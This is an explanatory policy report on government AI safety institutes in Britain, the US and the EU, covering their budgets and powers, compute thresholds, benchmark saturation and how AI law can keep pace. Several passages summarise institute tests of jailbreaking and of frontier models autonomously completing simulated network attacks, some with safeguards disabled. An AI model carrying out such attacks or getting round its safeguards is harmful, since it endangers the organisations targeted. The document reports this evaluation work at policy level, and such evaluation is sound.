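# How government AI safety institutes should engage with industry and researchers

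## What are government AI safety institutes, and whom do they work with?

An AI safety institute is a government technical body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and advises ministers and officials. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Nine countries and the European Union now take part in an international network of such bodies. Most institutes are small, recruit more researchers than administrators, and have no power to punish the companies whose models they test.

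AI safety institutes focus on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 defined them as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so the models that counted as frontier then no longer do. Developers are the companies that train and release frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

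### What an institute does

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes shared three functions (research, standards and cooperation), with testing central to each. Testing, or "evaluating", a model means setting it tasks and recording what it can do and how it behaves. By May 2024 the UK institute had tested whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack, supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that might be used for harm, or act on their own in ways people would struggle to control. It had also tested whether users could get round, or "jailbreak", a model's safeguards, which are the measures a developer adds to stop the model from giving dangerous help or acting harmfully.

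Anyone, including an institute, can run such tests once a model is on sale. Institutes also want developers to give them access before release for pre-deployment testing, while the developer can still strengthen a safeguard or delay the launch.

Research at Britain's AI Security Institute (the UK institute) covers more than testing. The institute studies how reliably models behave as their makers intend, how people could keep control of models that do not, whether models could conduct AI research or copy themselves unaided, and how AI might sway people's opinions. It has more than £15 million to give in grants to outside researchers, and it publishes some of its tools, including Inspect, a free software framework for running tests.

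Standards organisations usually write technical standards, which are agreed documents on how to build, measure or manage something, and institutes mostly supply material for them. The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to its official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it helps to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and works with other NIST staff to help industry develop voluntary standards. One current example is a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, on which NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027.

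Advice to ministers is harder to observe because much of it is private, but the UK institute's letter of 29 November 2026 to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, is partly public. Burnham read from it to a committee of MPs the next day, and *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) printed the exchange. The institute told Burnham that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, that there is evidence this is speeding up development, and that how far it will go is highly uncertain. It also judged that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). Companies' use of AI to build AI is internal work, so an institute with no contacts inside them would have had to rely on press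 reports and the companies' own announcements to learn about it.

Institutes usually cannot license a model, ban it or fine its developer. Araujo and colleagues regard this as partly an advantage, since a body without such powers needs less procedure, attracts less political trouble and can stay small, specialised and quick. They also suggest that being part of a government has probably helped institutes negotiate access, because companies that refuse to cooperate voluntarily risk firmer enforcement later. If that is right, being part of a government gives an institute little leverage when nobody expects the state to legislate.

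### Origins and changes of name

Government AI safety institutes follow a British model. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and announced in November, the month of the Bletchley summit, that the group would become the AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute the same month and placed it inside NIST, a Commerce Department agency with a long history in measurement. Japan followed in February 2024. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments launched the plan for a network of institutes. That August the US institute signed its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the agreements as the first of their kind between the US government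 and the industry.

The UK and US institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute in February, a change that BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* connects with a sharper focus on national security. It gained a team on criminal misuse and new partners in the Home Office and the defence ministry's science laboratory, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June, and in autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026),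 an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

The British institute's work seems to have changed less than its name. Its list of research areas still includes the alignment and control of AI systems, both central to "safety" in the older sense. The US centre's work changed more. NIST directs it towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre must also compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden backdoors in foreign models, and represent the country abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies", which makes it an advocate for the industry as well as a tester of its products.

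### Three bodies compared

The UK institute and the US centre both depend on companies agreeing to work with them. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham raised the dangers of AI with company heads in November 2026, asked them to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent testing. In the United States, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes the leading companies as partners that take part "on a voluntary basis".

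The EU AI Office is a different kind of body, set up by a European Commission decision of 24 January 2024. Its mandate is to oversee the EU's AI Act, with particular responsibility for general-purpose models (OECD, *EU AI Office*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

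Only a minority of staff at the European Commission's AI Office do the kind of work done at the other two. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office's other units deal with areas such as compliance, robotics, health and innovation policy.

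| | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | European Commission |
| Legal powers over developers | None of its own | None of its own | Information requests, evaluations, limits on market access, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Budget | £66 million a year | $10 million a year | €46.5 million in set-up money (2024) |
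| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | About a dozen in 2024 | More than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit |
| Access to models | Voluntary cooperation by developers | Voluntary agreements with developers | Legal right since August 2026 |
| Main sources | AI Security Institute | NIST; ABC News; Araujo and colleagues on staff | Stan; Agence Europe; Araujo and colleagues on budget |

The Associated Press put the US centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. The ratio is closer to one-ninth at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (October 2026), which converted £120 million into $161 million. At that rate, the UK institute's £66 million is about $89 million. Araujo and colleagues recorded the same US figure for 2024–25, before two more years of new models to test. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s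 ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the £120 million as new money for the UK institute to spend on testing, research and technical standards, which will widen the gap. The UK institute also has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion.

The US centre has had problems with leadership and staffing as well as funding. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, a successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. Staff have left, and on 30 September none of its six teams was hiring. Former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, an unusual request from a company whose models the centre tests. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by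 House Science* (2026) reports that in June the science committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it. Establishing the centre in law would make it harder for an administration to rename or redirect it.

The EU AI Office is larger, but it has a law to enforce. Stan (2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models just before the office's new powers began, slightly below Virkkunen's figure (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In a report summarised in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

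### Counterparts abroad

Other institutes have mostly chosen narrower work. Japan's planned to draw on tests from abroad and do no research and development of its own, while Singapore's and Canada's have written about how to test complete AI systems and how much evaluators should disclose. South Korea belongs to the international network and hosted its 2026 meeting. India is not on the list of members, and Araujo and colleagues found more interest there in AI's uses in health, education and farming.

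That network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

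The network aims to make tests in one country comparable with tests in another. Two laboratories can give the same model the same questions and get different scores because one allowed it more computing time, marked the answers more strictly, or put more effort into drawing out its best performance. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first joint guidance, which covers these choices as well as how to decide what a test is for and what records to keep. The guidance is advisory and chiefly for evaluators outside government.

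### The other parties

Developers know the most about their own models. They have the unreleased versions, the training details, their own test results and records of how customers use their products. Many also publish a safety framework, a policy stating which capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. But a developer does not normally see inside its rivals' unreleased models, and it has an obvious interest in a favourable assessment of its own. An institute that has agreements with several developers can compare their models. The US centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its partners in 2026, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Security agencies can also give institutes information about weapons and hostile states that a company may not be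 allowed to see.

Universities have experts in many fields, which helps with questions such as whether a chatbot changes people's political opinions, where psychologists and statisticians are needed as much as programmers. Academics can usually publish what they find, but they seldom get early access to a frontier model or the computing power to study one thoroughly. One way for universities to get involved is to join a larger group, such as NIST's consortium on AI measurement, which invites outside organisations to apply.

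Outside evaluators are people or organisations that test models and belong neither to the developer nor to the government. They predate the institutes. Araujo and colleagues date the growth of safety testing, within companies and a few non-profit groups, to late 2022 and early 2023. Evaluators bring experience in designing tests, sometimes across several developers' models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks that it built with the US centre. Evaluators have no right of access to models and see only what a developer or a government chooses to show them.

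Standards organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization, know how to get competing firms and countries to agree on standards that buyers and regulators can use. They do not generally test frontier models, so they need others to tell them which measurements work.

An institute therefore has partners for nearly everything it needs to learn, but only developers can give it access to their next model before release, and each new model can make last year's findings outdated. How should a small public body keep its knowledge and advice current when the companies it is supposed to check hold most of the information?

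## How quickly do fixed rules and tests fall behind AI?

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules that govern it. The American law professor Gary Marchant argued in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) that technologies were developing ever faster while the legal means of overseeing them were, "if anything, slowing down". Legislatures deadlock, agencies struggle to revise old regulations, and court cases take years. As a result, some problems fall under rules written for an earlier technology, and others get no meaningful oversight.

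Three decades before that, David Collingridge described a different difficulty, the "dilemma of control", in *The social control of technology* (1980). While a technology is new, nobody can predict its social effects. In his words, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Wikipedia, *Collingridge dilemma*, 2016). Once the effects are obvious, so many people and firms depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

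Passing laws twice as fast would narrow Marchant's gap, but it might make Collingridge's dilemma worse, because people write early rules before they know what the harm will be. Collingridge favoured choices that people can easily reverse if they turn out to be wrong, and did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma. Genus and Stirling's review of his work, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, discusses this kind of incrementalism. Pre-deployment testing helps with part of the dilemma, because an institute can sometimes observe a dangerous ability before anyone outside the company has used the system. But people also have to write tests in advance, and tests can go out of date just as laws do.

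### Training-compute thresholds

The European Union and the United States both began by using training compute to decide which AI models needed special attention. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters, the internal numbers adjusted during training, times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the same figure Meta published.

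Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher. It required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same threshold in a law on frontier models later that year.

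Officials had practical reasons for choosing compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, pointed out that a developer can estimate the total before training begins, and that large totals cost so much that small firms and universities automatically fall outside the rules. Compute also tracked capability fairly well, since for years models trained with more compute had been predictably better. The two thresholds reflected the state of the art in 2023. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, then the strongest model on sale, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The European threshold was therefore just below GPT-4's total, and the American threshold was above the total for every model then known.

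Better training methods have since weakened the link between compute and capability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of five to 14 months. If the eight-month rate continued for three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about 4 × 10²³, less than a twentieth of the legal threshold. Even at 14 months, the developer would need only about a sixth of the original compute.

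A model's performance also depends on the computation it uses after training, while working on a problem, which neither threshold counts. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK institute (AISI), reports that Anthropic's model got further in a simulated cyberattack the more text it could generate, right up to the institute's limit of 100 million tokens. Its training compute was the same throughout. A user with a large budget may therefore get more out of a model than its developer saw in testing, and a model below a legal threshold may perform like one above it.

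Meanwhile, training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations has become common. Epoch AI's *Over 30 AI Models Have Been Trained at the Scale of GPT-4* counted more than 30 such models as of June 2025. European officials therefore have a growing number of models to supervise, while some capable models may fall outside the presumption.

Compute thresholds are still of some use for identifying the leading companies, because the strongest models tend to be the most expensive to train. Heim and Koessler recommended them only as a first filter, to be followed by closer examination. Thresholds work less well for models behind the frontier. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to ten months behind the frontier in cyber skills, and it later measured a narrower gap. An ability that only the largest companies could produce last year may be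 widely available this year, and training compute is a poor guide to when that happens.

### Fixed tests

A capability test is more direct than a compute threshold because it measures what a model can do. But tests also become outdated. A test is "saturated" when the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

ARC-AGI-3 came close to saturation in about eight months. The ARC Prize Foundation published it in March 2026 as a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players have to explore, work out the aim and plan a series of moves. The foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve every game and the best AI models scored below 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% using a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart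 But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). On the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, below the 79% that Mowshowitz reported for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If a regulator had set a limit of 75% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have been above or below it depending on the software around the model.

ARC-AGI-3 measures general reasoning, so a high score is not in itself a sign of danger. The UK institute's "cyber ranges" measure something closer to a harm that governments worry about. They are simulated company networks on which the institute tests whether a model can carry out an entire attack without help. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all its attempts, compared with 16 for the next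 best model.

The network in The Last Ones was small, weakly defended and unmonitored, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. It also predicted that test networks without defences would soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower result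 is more informative, because one completed attack is enough to show that a model can do it.

The institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy. Designing, building and securing it took five months, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped to build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Earlier ranges had contained a weak path for models to find, but the designers did not plant one in Zero Energy, which follows many recommended defensive practices. They had also analysed likely threats beforehand, according to the institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026). The institute tested three OpenAI models on the range and published the results on 1 December 2026.

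| Model | Completed runs in which it solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

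AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the public would not get the same performance. No defenders were active on the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. It is still unknown how the models would fare against a company whose staff respond to alarms.

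Even so, Zero Energy went from too hard to too easy within one generation of models. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it and GPT-6 Astra always did, so the pass rate doesn't show how far GPT-6 Astra exceeds the required level. Time and cost are still informative. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, needed a little over a third of its predecessor's time. An institute that records time and cost can still learn from a test after the pass rate has reached 100%.

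Saturation also takes away an institute's best source of reassurance. When a model fails a demanding test, officials have some reason to believe it cannot do the harmful thing the test represents. Once every new model passes, they need a harder test before they can say anything reassuring about the next one.

Tests with several levels of difficulty may last longer. The security company Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, in challenges graded from "easy" to "elite". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rates on easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved an elite challenge. The same two models scored 0% and 100% on Zero Energy, so the graded test gives a much better picture of the gap between them.

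Hard tests are expensive to make, however, and they get more expensive as models improve. To learn how long a task takes people, testers have to pay skilled people to do it. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of expert work. Models cannot yet do much of the design work. METR, a non-profit group that measures the abilities of frontier models, asked models to design new tests, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This may change, since METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier.

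### Technical standards

The EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. High-risk AI includes systems that screen job applicants, score people's credit or control safety components in machines. The Act states the makers' duties in general terms and leaves the detail to technical standards. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law, so most companies would prefer to have the standard before the duties begin.

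The Commission gave the job to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the dates of the Digital Omnibus, the amendment that eventually postponed the duties.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by 30 April 2025 |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force. Most high-risk duties are due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2027 |
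| 30 April 2025 | The deadline passes and the standards are unfinished |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt exceptional measures to speed up the work, and put a draft on quality management out for public comment |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force, six days before most of the duties would have applied |
| 2 December 2027 | New date for most high-risk duties |
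| 2 August 2028 | New date for AI built into regulated products |

Most of the duties will apply four and a half years after the Commission's request. The missing standards were a large part of the Commission's case for postponement. A slow standard can therefore do more harm by delaying the law that relies on it than by going out of date.

But it would be a mistake to conclude that the standards are obsolete. They deal with particular uses of AI more than with frontier models, and good practice in keeping logs or managing quality does not change every few months. The delay is better evidence of how long a formal procedure can take than of how fast its results lose their value. (For general-purpose models the EU relies for now on a code of practice, which took much less time to write.)

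### What a doubling every 3.6 months would mean

METR's "time horizon" offers a rough way to compare such procedures with the pace of AI. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a collection of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model succeeds less often as the tasks get longer, and its time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need far less time.

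The longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that the best public models have a horizon of up to 27 hours. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d* over *t* months. The table shows this growth for three intervals at which a committee might revise a rule.

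| Time between revisions | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |
| 36 months | 35-fold | 1,000-fold |

Suppose a standard takes 36 months from first draft to publication. At the faster rate, the length of tasks that models can do would double ten times in that period, a 1,024-fold increase. If models could do 27-hour tasks when the committee started, they could do tasks of more than 27,000 hours when it finished, or roughly 14 years of full-time work for one person. If the committee reviewed its text every year, models could already do tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by the first review. The 14-year figure is so extreme that it also gives reason to doubt whether the trend can last three years.

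Small errors in the doubling time make a large difference over such a period. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Yet lengthening a 3.6-month doubling time by 10% would reduce the 1,000-fold growth to about 550-fold, and shortening it by 10% would increase the growth to about 2,200-fold. The horizons of individual models are even less certain. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest.

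A 1,000-fold increase in task length also does not mean that models become 1,000 times as capable. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

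METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check, and developers have concentrated on this kind of work. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration on several measures was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it might not extend to work that's harder to check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published on tasks inside their own companies. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious objection to using METR's figures to forecast what AI will do in ordinary workplaces, but it has less force for cyberattacks, where a model can often check whether a step has worked.

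Forecasters have trouble judging the pace of AI progress even over a few months. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later METR estimated that a new model had already reached 12 hours (margin of error 5.3 to 66 hours). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecasts for software "much too conservative". In November METR reported 27 hours, close to Cotra's original prediction, though it had changed its tasks in the meantime.

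Time horizons measure the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI models can complete. They do not directly measure danger. A model could take on month-long programming projects without becoming any better at helping someone make a weapon, and a short task may be enough to do serious harm. The growth in time horizons is still an argument against taking three years to draft rules tied to capability, even if we use the older, slower estimate of that growth. At that rate, horizons double every seven months and would grow 35-fold in three years.

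### Requirements that age slowly

People who favour firm rules can reply that thresholds and test scores make up only part of a law. Some requirements need no estimate of what models can do. A duty to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days works as well for a model released in 2030 as for one released today. It also helps with Collingridge's dilemma, since officials learn from incident reports about harms that nobody foresaw when the law was written. Whistleblower protection has the same advantage, because employees can report a danger whether or not legislators had thought of it.

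Keeping a model's files secure is another lasting duty, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The duty lasts longer than the methods used to meet it. Zero Energy had no defenders at work but followed many recommended practices, and GPT-6.2 Astra still broke into it every time. A law could avoid going out of date as fast as a test by requiring protection against current attacks instead of listing the security measures a developer must use.

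Marchant's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* draws a broader conclusion and recommends "soft law" for AI, meaning guidelines, codes and other commitments that governments cannot directly enforce. Marchant concedes that soft law might be "the worst form of governance, except for all the others". His argument is persuasive for numbers and technical methods, which are easier to revise outside a statute. It is weaker for duties that do not need frequent revision, such as an employer's duty not to dismiss employees for speaking up, because a promise that no court will enforce gives those employees little protection.

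The parts of a rule that go out of date quickly are its numbers and technical details, such as a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a pass mark on a named test or a list of approved defences. Duties and procedures last much longer, for example an obligation to test a model before release, report what goes wrong or keep records that an official can inspect. But who has to perform a duty usually depends on a number. The EU's requirement to report serious incidents with the most capable models applies mainly to developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, and California's law covers models above 10²⁶. If nobody updates those numbers, the duties will end up applying to the wrong companies.

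## Can a law be written so that it keeps up?

Fixed rules have advantages, even though many have gone out of date. A developer that knows a duty begins at 10²⁵ operations can plan for it before training starts, and its lawyers do not have to guess what an official will consider reasonable. The number is the same for every company, regardless of its political connections. Fixed rules are also cheaper to enforce. A regulator needs only two dates to show that a company reported an incident late, but it needs experts to show that a company was careless, and the company can usually afford to pay its own experts more.

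Fixed rules also leave less room for private bargaining. When officials decide case by case what a duty requires, companies can persuade them each time. This often happens in meetings without rivals or journalists, where the developer knows far more about its model than the officials do. A published deadline is much harder to negotiate away. A law that keeps up with AI would need to preserve as much of this protection against bargaining as possible while letting the technical detail change.

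### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards, and an influential account of the difference comes from Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, as with a speed limit of 50 km/h. A standard gets most of its content afterwards, when a judge or regulator decides whether somebody was driving at a reasonable speed. (A standard in this sense is not a technical standard. A CEN document on how to keep logs is a technical standard, and much of what it contains would be rules for Kaplow.)

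Rules take more effort to write than broad standards, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance. They take less effort to use, because under a standard each company has to predict how officials will judge it, and the officials have to work out the answer every time. Suppose *F* is the extra effort of writing a rule, *s* is the effort saved each time somebody applies it, and *n* is the number of times somebody does. The rule is worth writing if *n* × *s* is greater than *F*.

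Speed limits easily pass this test because they apply to millions of journeys. A rule on testing frontier AI models before release would apply far less often. If ten developers each released four frontier models a year, officials would use the rule 40 times a year. If it went out of date after six months, they would have used it only 20 times before they had to pay for a new one. Each use might still save a lot of money, since judging a frontier model from scratch is expensive, but a short life is a strong reason not to write a detailed rule. It matters much less for a simple rule, such as a reporting deadline, that costs little to write and rarely needs changing.

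Jonas Schuett and colleagues applied the distinction to frontier AI in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), using the word "principles" for broad standards. A requirement that AI systems be safe and secure is a principle, while a requirement to test for particular dangerous capabilities under a set protocol is a rule. Schuett and colleagues treat these as two ends of a scale, and ask how specific each requirement should be at most and who should specify it. They applied these questions to nine safety practices, including model evaluations, reporting vulnerabilities and protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model.

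Schuett and colleagues advise starting with principles, having a regulator closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently building up that regulator's expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific as people learn which practices work. This advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. It also depends heavily on the close monitoring. A regulator that cannot judge for itself whether a model is safe will probably end up accepting the developer's opinion, and in that case a slightly outdated rule would have been better for the public.

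### Duties in statute, details with an expert body

One way to combine the two is to put lasting duties in an act of parliament and let other bodies set the technical detail. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) proposed this for Britain while the government was drafting an AI bill. The bill would require well-resourced developers to manage risks and report on their models. It would mostly leave thresholds, access to models, evaluation metrics and reporting formats to government departments, regulators and expert bodies such as the UK institute.

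The paper recommended against copying companies' voluntary commitments straight into the act, because some would not work well as legal requirements. It also said that compute alone probably could not identify the right models. It predicted that a threshold would need to combine several measures, such as compute and training cost, and that officials would have to keep updating it.

Under this plan, the UK institute would develop tests, monitor whether companies comply and publish its findings, but other bodies would impose penalties. Existing regulators would enforce the law where they could. Until the government had settled their responsibilities or created a new regulator, ministers could impose penalties based on the institute's evidence.

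The Tony Blair Institute pointed to Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as a model. The act sets a lasting aim that self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. After consultation, the transport secretary writes a statement of safety principles, which Parliament can reject. Ministers can rewrite such a statement in months without reopening the act.

But ministers can weaken the details as quickly as they can strengthen them. Many of these details are set in statutory instruments, which Parliament can generally accept or reject but not amend. It rarely rejects one, and by 2024 the House of Commons had not annulled any since 1979. The paper's main protection against this is to make the UK institute independent by law. It cites the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was supposed to become independent, never did, and became less effective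 as a result. Requiring ministers to publish the institute's advice, and their reasons for rejecting any of it, would make it even harder to weaken the details unnoticed.

Britain has a further problem, because most frontier models come from companies based elsewhere. The paper accepted that fines have limited effect on such companies and that Britain would struggle to block a release worldwide. Its contributors included staff of Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, though they did not necessarily endorse every point.

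The paper suggested early 2025 as the ideal time to introduce the bill. At the end of 2026, the UK institute still depends on voluntary cooperation. Delegation speeds up later changes to a law, but Parliament has to pass the law first.

### A general duty with a code beneath it

The EU has already enacted a layered law. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models with "systemic risk", Article 55 adds duties on testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. The testing must include attempts to make the model misbehave, but the article doesn't list specific tests or set pass marks, so these duties are closer to broad standards than to rules.

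The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and about 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others could comment. The work took a little over nine months, and the code came out ten weeks after the legal deadline of 2 May.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk. They agree to write a safety framework, test each model, decide whether its risks are acceptable before going ahead, and send the AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer has two days after learning of a serious and irreversible disruption to critical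 infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms.

| Layer | Who can change it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Duties in the AI Act | European Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | New legislation, usually over a year or more |
| Compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations | Commission | A delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block within three months, or six if they extend the period |
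| Code of Practice | Drafters convened by the AI Office; the Commission and member states then assess the result | Review expected at least every two years |
| A developer's own safety framework | The developer | Whenever risks or methods change, with an assessment at least once a year |

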